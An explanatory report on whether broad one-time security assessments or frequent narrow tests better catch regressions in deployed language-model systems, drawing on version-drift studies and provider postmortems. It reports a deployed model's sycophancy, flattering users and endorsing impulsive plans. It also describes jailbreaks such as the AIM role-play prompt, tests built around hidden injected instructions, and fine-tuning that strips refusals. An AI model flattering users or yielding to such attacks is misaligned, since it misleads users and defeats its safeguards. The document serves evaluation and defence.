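# One-time comprehensive security assessments or frequent narrow tests: which better catches regressions in deployed language-model systems

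## What is a regression in a deployed language-model system, and how do the two kinds of testing look for one?

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written requests with text. Companies build these models into customer-service assistants, coding tools and medical software, and add instructions, documents, filters and other programs. The deployed system is the model together with these additions, as users encounter it. It changes often, and a change that improves one thing can damage another. In April 2026, for example, an instruction meant to shorten the answers of Claude Code, a programming assistant, lowered the quality of its work, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

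Software engineers call this kind of damage a regression. When it affects a safety behaviour, such as refusing to hand over private data, the people who run the system can detect it in two familiar ways. They can commission a comprehensive assessment, in which experts usually spend days or weeks examining the whole system as it stands at one date. Or they can write scoped tests, which are narrow, repeatable checks of named behaviours, cheap enough to run often. How well either method works depends a good deal on which part of the system changed and whether anyone knew about the change.

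### What can change, and who knows about it

Two organisations usually share control of a deployed system. The provider trains and serves the model, and the deployer builds a product on it. (For Claude Code, Anthropic is both.)

Deployers request a model by name, and some names are tied more firmly than others to a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to leaving a named model's weights, the numbers produced by training, unchanged. An updated model gets a new name. A version that the provider presents as unchanging is often called a dated snapshot because many providers put a date in its name, though Anthropic's newer model names carry the same commitment without a date.

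An alias, by contrast, points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company moved its alias `chat-latest` to a new version on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, and OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes aliases that move to each new stable Gemini model automatically. Providers can also redirect requests for a specific version. On 8 October 2026 Google announced that requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, released eight weeks earlier, now went to `gemini-3.8-flash`, so a deployer who had chosen the earlier version and changed nothing since was running a different model.

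A system's behaviour can also change while the model's weights stay fixed, because the software that serves the model can change. This software includes the router that directs each request, the safety classifiers that screen for harmful content, and the sampling logic that picks each next word from the model's probabilities. Anthropic warns that updates to these components occasionally cause minor differences even when the model's name stays the same. The classifiers matter most for security, since an answer they used to block may start reaching users. Repairs can also change behaviour. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the two models encoded images, which affected quality rather than security. It advised developers whose products take images to rerun their evaluations.

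The deployer controls most of the rest, but different people within it may control different parts. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that edits to a prompt template or a document collection can alter behaviour with no visible change to the host application's code. For example, someone who corrects a help page may not know that an assistant uses it.

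| Part of the system | Who changes it | How the deployer learns of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Provider | A new name, a changelog entry or a retirement notice |
| Serving software | Provider | Sometimes a changelog entry, sometimes only the altered behaviour |
| Settings | Provider (defaults) and deployer (its own choices) | The provider's changelog; the deployer's own records |
| System prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) | Deployer | Its own records |
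| Tools (programs the model can call) | Deployer, provider or an outside company | Its own records, or a notice from whoever runs the tool |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever edits the collection | Only if the editors tell the team behind the assistant |
| Filters | Deployer (its own) and provider (its safety classifiers) | Its own records; for the provider's filters, as for serving software |

### Which failures are regressions

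A regression is a behaviour that met its requirement before a change and fails it afterwards. To call a failure a regression, testers need a stated requirement and a result from before the change.

A regression is a failure introduced by a change to a system that previously behaved correctly. For example, a bank's assistant must never disclose one customer's balance to another. In June a tester asks for a stranger's balance, claiming to be the stranger's daughter, and the assistant refuses. If the bank moves to a newer model in September and the assistant gives the figure in response to the same request, word for word, that is a regression. If the tester instead asks in Welsh for the first time in September and gets the balance, the update may not be the cause, because the June version might have answered in Welsh too. It is also not a regression if the bank changes nothing and the assistant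 fails against a jailbreak (a way of wording a request so that the model drops its restrictions) that was first published in August, because only the attackers' knowledge has changed.

An audit in September may report all three problems, and the bank has to deal with all of them. Going back to the June model would fix only the regression, so the other two need different remedies.

Testers can tell them apart by rerunning the attack on the old version, if it still runs. Anyone who used the older Gemini model through Google's API can no longer do this, because Google now routes requests for the old name to the new model. The remaining evidence is the stored record of the June tests, which covers only the questions testers asked at the time.

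Zhou's category, "instability under change and drift", is broader than regression as defined here. It covers any system that passes its tests and later degrades, including because users start asking different questions. A change in users' questions without a change in the system is not a regression, although scores on a repeated test that uses fresh user questions might still fall.

### Scoring the same tests before and after

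Attack success rate is the share of adversarial test prompts that draw a harmful response. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls it the standard metric for the security of an AI application. Refusal rate is the share of prompts that the system declines to answer. A high refusal rate is usually good on harmful prompts but a fault on ordinary ones. If a pharmacy's assistant starts refusing routine questions about dosage after an update, that is also a regression. The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because a system can respond harmlessly to a harmful prompt without refusing it. Zhou, for example, counts both refusals and safe redirections as passes.

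A negative flip is a single test case that the old version passed and the new version fails. Averages can hide negative flips. Suppose the bank keeps 200 adversarial prompts, and the old version responds harmfully to 40 of them, an attack success rate of 20%. The new version handles 25 of those 40 safely but responds harmfully to 10 prompts that the old version refused. It now fails 15 + 10 = 25 prompts, so the attack success rate drops to 12.5%. If every safe response is a refusal, the refusal rate rises from 80% to 87.5%. Both averages improve even though the new version fails ten prompts that the old version handled safely. If all ten are requests for another customer's balance, the update has broken the requirement the bank cared about most.

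Researchers calculate the rate of flips in two ways, so readers need to check which one a paper uses. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early computer-vision paper on the subject, divides the flips by all test cases, which gives the bank a rate of 10/200, or 5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 10/160, or 6.25%.

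Updates that improve overall accuracy often make some previously correct answers wrong, at least in tests of quality. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family label online comments as toxic or not, and compared the models in pairs as if each newer one were an update. When overall accuracy rose, at least one previously correct label became wrong in 87.9% of cases. That is a low bar, since the test sets contained 1,000 comments and 174 discussions. In a more telling case, an update raised one prompt's accuracy by 7.7 percentage points but made 1.8% of the previously correct labels wrong. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and the study tested classification with no attacker involved.

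Ordinary regression testing has to be adapted for language models because individual answers flip so readily. In conventional software, one failed test points to a bug. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), which brought the study of negative flips to language tasks, adds that engineers cannot split a neural network into functions and test each one separately. Ma and colleagues propose testing on slices, which are groups of related cases such as all toxic comments about politics, and raising an alarm only when a slice's score moves past a threshold. That suits a content moderator who expects some errors. For the bank's balance requests, a sensible threshold may be zero. But because of randomness, the same system can refuse a prompt on Monday and answer it on Tuesday, so testers need to repeat a failed test before blaming the update.

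Comparing attack success rates across versions can be misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rate counts attack goals achieved rather than individual attempts, so it depends heavily on how many tries each goal gets. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The researchers sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta. They measured a success rate of 83% when they took the most harmful of 50 responses to each prompt, at a setting that makes output highly random. Earlier researchers had reported 31% for the same model and prompts with one try each.

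The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether a response is harmful, introduces a second distortion. If α is the true attack success rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally unsafe systems (α = 50% for both) and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge makes a different mix of errors on each system, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. If these were two versions of one system, a new style of refusal that the judge misreads could look like a 14-point regression. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same prompts, number of tries and settings, and someone has to check the judge's verdicts on both versions' responses.

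### A typical assessment and a typical scoped test

A comprehensive assessment covers the whole system rather than the bare model, because a harmless model can become hazardous once it can operate a web browser or a payment system. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, argues for this breadth in a post about its researchers' paper *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as attackers. The researchers want red teams to test the product in its real setting, through long conversations and tool outputs, and to try to evade its monitoring.

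This kind of work requires specialists, who use their intuition to decide what to try. They write a report of weaknesses with examples, perhaps ranked by severity. The assessment is hard to repeat, since a different team, or the same team a year later, would try other things. For many purposes this doesn't matter. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as an existence proof, showing that a system can fail in some way nobody had thought of, but not trying to measure how often. But an existence proof has no baseline, so even an excellent assessment may not show whether any of the weaknesses it found are new.

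A scoped test starts from a requirement. For an assistant in clinical-research software, Zhou suggests a set of prompts that ask for things outside the product's remit, such as a diagnosis, with the expected response to each written beforehand. Another test plants invented patient names and record numbers in documents the assistant can read, then tries to get the assistant to reveal them. It fails if any of them appears where it should not. A third hides instructions in a document and passes only if the assistant ignores them. Software can judge most of these results, and an expert reviews the doubtful ones. The team can then compare the list of passes and failures with the previous list.

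Zhou assembles such cases into a regression suite, a stored set that a team reruns after changes, comparing the new results with earlier ones. The team ignores differences in wording and looks for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal. When a red team's attack succeeds, testers turn it into a reproducible case and add it to the suite, because a set that never grows becomes outdated. Zhou proposes this design based on the literature and product experience, and does not measure how many regressions it catches.

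Repeating a test also depends on keeping access to the tools that run it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the company's Evals platform, with existing evaluations becoming read-only on 31 October. A deployer who keeps a test suite there has to move both the suite and its old results.

### Breadth, frequency and trigger

A tester decides how broad a test is, how often it runs, and whether a date or a change in the system triggers it. The terms "one-time comprehensive assessment" and "frequent narrow tests" specify the first two but not the third. If narrow tests catch a regression that an annual audit missed, the reason may be their frequency or their trigger, and their narrowness may even have made the regression harder to find.

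Other combinations exist, and some of them are attractive.

| Breadth | What starts the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | A change | A large automated suite on every prompt edit; a new red-team exercise after a redesign |
| Broad | A date | An annual audit by outside experts |
| Narrow | A change | A few dozen refusal checks on every model update |
| Narrow | A date | The same checks every night, whether or not anyone reports a change |

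After the April 2026 trouble, Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of evaluations, for each model separately, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Automation makes it possible to test this broadly and this often. But the promise covers only coding quality, no results have yet been published on what the suite catches, and an automated suite of any size contains only cases that somebody has already written. Experts can also test after changes. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* recommends red teaming in cycles, and especially after a structural revision of the application. A narrow test run only once, before launch, covers little and goes out of date just as an old audit does.

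Testing on a fixed schedule can catch a change much later than testing after each update, as OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias shows. The company introduced the alias on 28 May 2026, then pointed it to a new version three times, at successive intervals of 27, 43 and 62 days. A deployer who tested at each changelog entry would have run three tests after the first, each on a newly released version. A deployer who tested on the first day of each quarter would have tested the June version after a week and the August version after eight weeks, and would not test the October version until January.

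However, tests triggered by changes can miss a change that nobody announces. Zhou's suite runs automatically when the model version, prompt templates, retrieval ranking or document collection changes. It isn't triggered by a provider's update to its router or safety classifiers, and a deployer could hardly add that trigger without being told of the update. For those changes, Zhou relies on selected tests that run periodically against the live system.

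## How much does behaviour change between model versions, and under an unchanged model name?

Researchers measure how much a model's behaviour changes by asking it the same questions on two dates. Most compare successive versions, but some retest a model name that the provider presents as fixed to see whether its results have changed. Much of this work concerns quality or fairness, so the security findings are based on fewer tests.

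### Two versions of ChatGPT, three months apart

In 2023 OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT ran on two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and developers could choose between a March and a June version of each. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the two versions of each model on the same questions in eight tasks, from arithmetic to medical exams. The models are long out of date, but later studies have largely copied the design.

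For the security part, the researchers wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%, so its June version answered at least six questions that the March version had not. The researchers then repeated each question using AIM, a jailbreak prompt with instructions to play an amoral, unfiltered chatbot. Under this attack, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% in March to 31% in June, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 100% to 96%.

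Six extra answers out of 100 is a small change, and randomness may account for some of it. GPT-4's improvement is far too large for randomness to explain. But AIM was the most popular entry in a public collection of jailbreaks, so OpenAI could have trained against it specifically. GPT-4 might have improved less against an obscure attack.

The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, one of the largest changes in quality. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and when the researchers removed them, 70% of the programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. The update would have broken software that ran the code directly, even though the model had become better at programming. GPT-4 also explained its refusals at length in March but often just apologised in June, and this kind of change in style can mislead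 an automated judge.

On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. At most about 14% of the questions were negative flips, where a right answer became wrong. The share would be lower if some answers changed from one wrong option to another.

A model can answer the same question differently even when it hasn't been updated, and Chen and colleagues measured this for one task. They put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to GPT-3.5 and found that 27% of its opinions differed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% differed for March and 7.0% for June, so the update changed several times as many opinions as repetition alone. They report no such check for the sensitive questions.

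### From one model to its successor

A move to a new model generation is a bigger step than a three-month update. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models, and later their four successors, with the same 726 adversarial prompts. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote the prompts, which covered illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half used text alone, and the other half made the same requests with an image included. Raters who did not know which model had written each response then scored it from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful".

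The published rating counts give the following shares. A "stock refusal" is a generic reply such as "I can't help with that".

| Older and newer model | Ratings of any harm | Ratings of moderate harm or worse | Stock refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15% → 13% | 63% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 11% → 19% | 6% → 8% | 13% → 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 53% → 43% | 2% → 0.8% |
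| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 27% | 31% → 40% |

Ford and colleagues summarise this as a rise in attack success rate of 8 points for GPT and 10 for Claude, with falls of 7 points for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen. Their results section puts Claude Sonnet 3.5 below 3% and GPT-4o between about 4% and 7%, which does not fit the summary because it would imply rises of more than 16 points for Claude and about 21 for GPT. An appendix table gives 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 19% for GPT-4o. These figures agree with the summary and with the rating counts, apart from a gap of under two points between the table and the counts for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The appendix figures are therefore the better ones to use, but Ford and colleagues do not explain where the lower figures came from.

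The change of raters is a more serious problem. Seventeen people rated the older models' responses and twelve rated the newer ones'. The statistical analysis of refusals lists 29 participants, which suggests that nobody took part in both rounds. The raters disagreed most often over whether a response was harmless or mildly harmful, and GPT's increase is entirely in "mildly harmful" ratings. A new panel that used that label more freely could produce the same increase without any change in the model. The evidence against Claude is somewhat stronger because its more serious ratings also rose, though only from 6% to 8%. But the new panel gave Pixtral and Qwen better results than before, so a stricter panel can't be the whole explanation.

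Changes in the rating panel are less of a problem when comparing text prompts with image prompts, because the same people rated both kinds within each round. For GPT, the attack success rate fell from 30% to 26% on text prompts but rose from 9% to 27% on prompts with images. A change of panel seems unlikely to have moved the two rates in opposite directions. A deployer who tested the upgrade with text alone would have recorded an improvement and missed the rise in successful attacks through images.

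The refusal figures also contradict part of the paper's explanation. Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm ratings to the highest refusal rates in both rounds, but by their own counts GPT-4o gave far more stock refusals than Claude in the first round, and Qwen Omni gave far more in the second. GPT-5 gave almost none, yet raters still judged 73% of its responses harmless. A test that counted only stock phrases would have shown refusals falling from 63% for GPT-4o to nearly zero for GPT-5, which would have looked like a severe regression. These results come from single exchanges in US English with models accessed directly through their providers' APIs, and a deployer's own prompt and filters could change them considerably.

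Researchers can study a longer series of open models because anyone can download the weights and old versions remain available. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed four lines of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) through three generations each. They used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), of which one tests truthfulness, two test social bias and two relate to safety. Each line moved to a new generation twice, which gave 40 score changes across the four lines and five benchmarks.

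The average change, ignoring direction, was 8.00 percentage points. To estimate how much change chance alone could produce, the researchers simulated models whose underlying success rates stayed constant. For each model line, benchmark and prompt format, they averaged the success rates of the three generations and drew random scores from that average. The simulated scores changed by 2.22 points on average, and only one simulation in a thousand averaged more than 3.30. The comparison is approximate, because the simulation treats the three prompt formats as independent and doesn't account for every model answering the same questions. But the gap between the observed and simulated changes is wide, and it remained so when the researchers left out any one benchmark or model line.

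Scores fell in 19 of the 40 steps between generations (47.5%), about the proportion that random movement would produce. On the two safety benchmarks, 7 of 16 steps were declines and the average change was 6.4 points. Neither benchmark involves an attacker, however. In one, the model has to recognise toxic statements, and in the other it has to say whether it would refuse a request. The researchers derived the correct answers by applying simple rules to the datasets' labels.

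Several features of the design could have exaggerated the changes. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Fan and colleagues compressed them to run them. They also cut every response off at 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. In one of their three prompt formats, they invited the model to reason first and took the last option letter it wrote as its answer. A newer model that reasons at greater length might reach the limit before giving its answer and be marked wrong. This may have contributed to the study's steepest drop, in Qwen's truthfulness score, from 51.3% to 24.7% between its second and third generations.

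Fan and colleagues also kept only total scores, so nobody can count the negative flips. They conclude that a score applies only to the exact version tested and that deployers should retest after each materially new release. They decline to recommend an interval in months because the releases in their sample came zero to nine months apart.

### The same model name, a year later

All of these studies compare models that the provider regards as different. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a fairness audit with no attacker, also tested whether the same model name still returned the same behaviour a year later. The models played a venture capitalist who reads a short start-up pitch and decides whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, so any systematic difference in the amounts showed a preference for one kind of founder.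 The runs took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Each used 5,400 calls, and the whole study used 248,400 calls.

Only one of the four models in the first round, OpenAI's dated snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, was still available by the same route a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts again and compared nine preferences: for graduates of elite universities, for women, for five ethnic or national origins relative to White Americans, and for universities in China and Britain relative to those in the United States. Facchini expressed each preference as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

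The preference for elite graduates fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and the preference for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of all nine preferences gave a p-value of 0.005, meaning that if nothing had changed, differences this large across the whole set would occur about once in 200 such comparisons.

The joint result does not identify which preferences changed, and when Facchini tested them one at a time, none passed the stricter standard, partly because there were few names. If the 5,400 calls count as the sample, several changes are significant, including the French and elite ones, but those results apply only to these 36 founders. A conclusion about French founders in general requires treating the names as the sample, and only six were French. The p-value for the French change was then 0.015.

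Testing nine preferences also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to have changed by chance. Facchini used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. This raised the p-value for the French preference to 0.131, well above the usual limit of 0.05. The joint test can detect a change that the single tests miss because it combines several moderate changes, none of which is convincing alone. The single tests were also weak. After the correction, a preference based on origin had to change by 0.34 to 0.47 for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but the French preference changed by only 0.30.

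Facchini ran the same model again five weeks later, in October 2026. The elite preference was 0.38, almost the same as in September, and it had changed about ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks. The preferences concerning women and Latinx founders changed about as much over the five weeks as over the year, so their yearly differences may be ordinary variation between runs. No single preference changed significantly over either period, so the case for a real yearly change depends mostly on the joint test.

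That test has weaknesses. Facchini chose the hypothesis after collecting the data for both years. The 2025 responses don't record which model produced them, and OpenAI's billing history no longer goes back that far, so the saved program is the only record of what the audit requested. The audit also found evidence of stability, since it could rule out a change as large as 0.2 for five of the nine preferences, including the elite one. The snapshot probably shifted somewhat, for reasons nobody outside OpenAI can determine.

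In the five-week reruns of other models, those from Mistral and DeepSeek showed no change that remained significant after correction, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did. Its elite preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under an unchanged name. Anthropic may have served the model differently during the October run, because the first five of its 25 repetitions took 48 minutes and the other twenty took 18. The elite preference of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to fall from 0.34 to 0.17. But it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, so the September and October results may differ only because the model is erratic. Facchini reran each model only once and so could not estimate how much each normally varies. A tester who compares only two runs has the same problem.

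These effect sizes do not apply to security. An average preference over thousands of calls can drift by a tenth of a standard deviation and barely affect any individual decision. But a security requirement concerns particular requests, and an attacker can choose the wording and keep trying. A small shift might leave a model's refusals intact or let through the one prompt an attacker needs, and a study of investments can't show which is more likely.

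The possible causes do apply, because the same software serves harmless and harmful requests. Facchini's review of provider documents found a statement by OpenAI that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter a model's output. The review also found that Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights. Results from a jailbreak test in early June might therefore no longer have applied to the system in use in July.

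### How long a tested model stays available

The withdrawal of the other three models in the 2025 audit matters as much to security testers as to fairness auditors. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1 for the audit, ended pay-per-use access to it on 14 May 2026. Mistral retired `mistral-large-2411` on 31 May, and Google shut down `gemini-2.0-flash` on 1 June. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down the fourth model, the GPT-4.1 snapshot, on 14 January 2027. The newer models did not all last through the study either. Google redirected `gemini-3.7-flash` in October, before that month's run, so Facchini had to test its replacement.

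Notice periods determine how long a deployer has to test a replacement. Facchini compared what five providers and hosts promised for models in general release, according to their public documents on 29 October 2026, with what they did.

| Provider or host | Minimum notice it states | Notice it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months (3 for specialised variants) | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for `mistral-large-2411` |
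| Google | None for stable models | 3.5 months for `gemini-2.0-flash` |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement in the study |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks (3 days for redirects) | A removal date only, for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare a stated minimum with the notice given, the provider gave about half of what its documents promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model or notice of changes, and the notice periods appear in documentation that the provider can edit at any time. One person collected and classified these passages, with help from a language model, and large customers may have negotiated better terms privately. Still, every stated notice period is much shorter than the year for which a bias audit remains valid under New York City's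 hiring law.

A deployer can't assume that test results for one model version hold for its replacement. The older DeepSeek model funded elite and other founders at similar rates, with a gap of 7 percentage points, but gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. In its successor, the difference in amount shrank to about €9,400, while the gap in funding rates grew to 33 percentage points. An auditor who measured only the amounts again would have reported progress and missed that the preference for elite founders had shifted to the decision about whom to fund.

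The general tendency, however, stayed the same across every change of model. Models from five providers favoured elite graduates in all sixteen runs on the original pitch. Ford and colleagues found a similar pattern with attacks, with Pixtral remaining the most vulnerable family and Claude the least across both generations. A deployer may therefore still be able to use an old assessment to see roughly which risks matter, even when its figures no longer describe the current system.

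### Why a change to one behaviour moves others

Providers often change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the responses they want. This adjusts the same weights that produce all the model's other responses, including refusals, so training that makes a model more helpful with spreadsheets may also affect how it responds to a request for someone's home address.

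*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that models trained to refuse harmful requests complied with them more often after being fine-tuned on ordinary collections of harmless instructions and helpful answers. One plausible explanation is that such collections contain hardly any refusals, so the models learn to comply more readily in general.

A 2025 follow-up, *Attack via Overfitting* by Xie, Song and Luo, removed a model's refusals by training it on only ten harmless examples. The researchers designed this training to do damage, so their result shows how fragile refusals can be but is little evidence of how often a well-intentioned update breaks them. Providers can also include refusals in their training examples and test for safety before release, which a company adapting a model for its own product may not think to do. Neither study is a basis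 for estimating how often providers' updates cause regressions.

The 2023 update to GPT-4 may be an example of such side effects. The updated model answered fewer sensitive questions, but it also answered fewer opinion polls, where its response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. When Chen and colleagues told it not to apologise or mention being an AI, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. They suggest that many of the changes they measured occurred because the model had become worse at following instructions, and they suspect that OpenAI had also strengthened its safety measures. OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed, so it is unclear whether the weaker instruction-following and the stronger safety measures had a common cause.

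Some regressions appeared only when a prompt combined instructions. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 three simple formatting instructions, such as adding a comma to each word or removing quotation marks. When each instruction was given alone, the June version's accuracy was within 4 points of the March version's. When a prompt asked for both the commas and the removal of quotation marks, the June version's accuracy was 24 points lower. The test covered only formatting, but a deployed system's prompt also contains many instructions, and a suite that checks each one separately could miss such a failure.

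## How did known regressions get past testing?

When an update goes badly wrong in public, the company sometimes explains how it got through testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok) have done this for nine changes that reached users between April 2025 and April 2026. Most of these changes lowered the quality of answers. None is a proven case of a model becoming easier to attack, though one of Grok's comes close. They still matter to security testers because a change that weakens a model's refusals can get through testing in the same ways.

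### Nobody tested the behaviour that changed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive plans. This violated OpenAI's published rules for its models, which already discouraged sycophancy.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal in training. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, the company had acknowledged in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

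OpenAI tested the combined model on its stored sets of questions, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

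Experts who talked to the model came closest to finding the fault. Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was a particularly poor guide because it measured whether users approved of the model, and a sycophantic model can be expected to do well on that measure.

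By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. The company edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was live for about five days, so an annual assessment on a random date would have had little more than a 1% chance of falling in that period. A narrow sycophancy test run on every update would probably have caught the change, but only if somebody had thought to include one. OpenAI's broad examination before the launch did raise a doubt, but the company had no rule for stopping a launch on those grounds.

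OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems would be reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It planned an extra trial with volunteers for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists separate safety documents for some small updates, including one to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026.

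A year later, Anthropic did test the quality that its change damaged, but too narrowly. In spring 2026 it traced complaints about Claude Code to three unrelated changes. The last was the system-prompt instruction to shorten answers, which limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic released the instruction on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression.

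While investigating the complaints, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation) and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after four days.

This incident offers the most direct evidence of any here that a broad test run when a system changes can catch what a narrower one misses, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic ran the broader set when it already suspected a problem, and it doesn't report how many evaluations the set contained or how much their scores normally vary. In a large set, one score could drop by 3% by chance, although a similar drop on two models makes that less likely. A 3% drop on one evaluation also might not have stopped the release. Anthropic adds that the instruction caused harm in combination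 with other changes to the prompt, so a test of that line alone might not have revealed a problem.

### The tests ran under different conditions from real use

Another of the Claude Code changes introduced a bug that appeared only when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed the program to discard old reasoning when a user resumed an idle session, to make resuming cheaper. The program should have done this once, but a mistake in the code made it do so again on every later turn, and the model became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

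The change passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version customers used. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause and released a fix on 10 April, after 15 days.

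One narrow test could have caught the regression by leaving a session idle for an hour, resuming it, continuing for several turns, and checking that the program still sent the model its recent reasoning. A larger suite of coding tasks would not have helped if every task began in a new session. The engineers who wrote the change were best placed to think of the idle-session test, while outside experts on an annual visit would have had no particular reason to try it.

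Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This suggests a review could now catch such a bug before any behavioural test runs, though Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the reviewer raises. The company also decided to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code.

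In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three overlapping faults in the software that serves its models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes them in unusual detail. None of the faults involved a change to a model's weights.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs, which returned worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished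 rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September.

On 25 August a faulty setting began to corrupt some answers. Users who wrote in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the reply, or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

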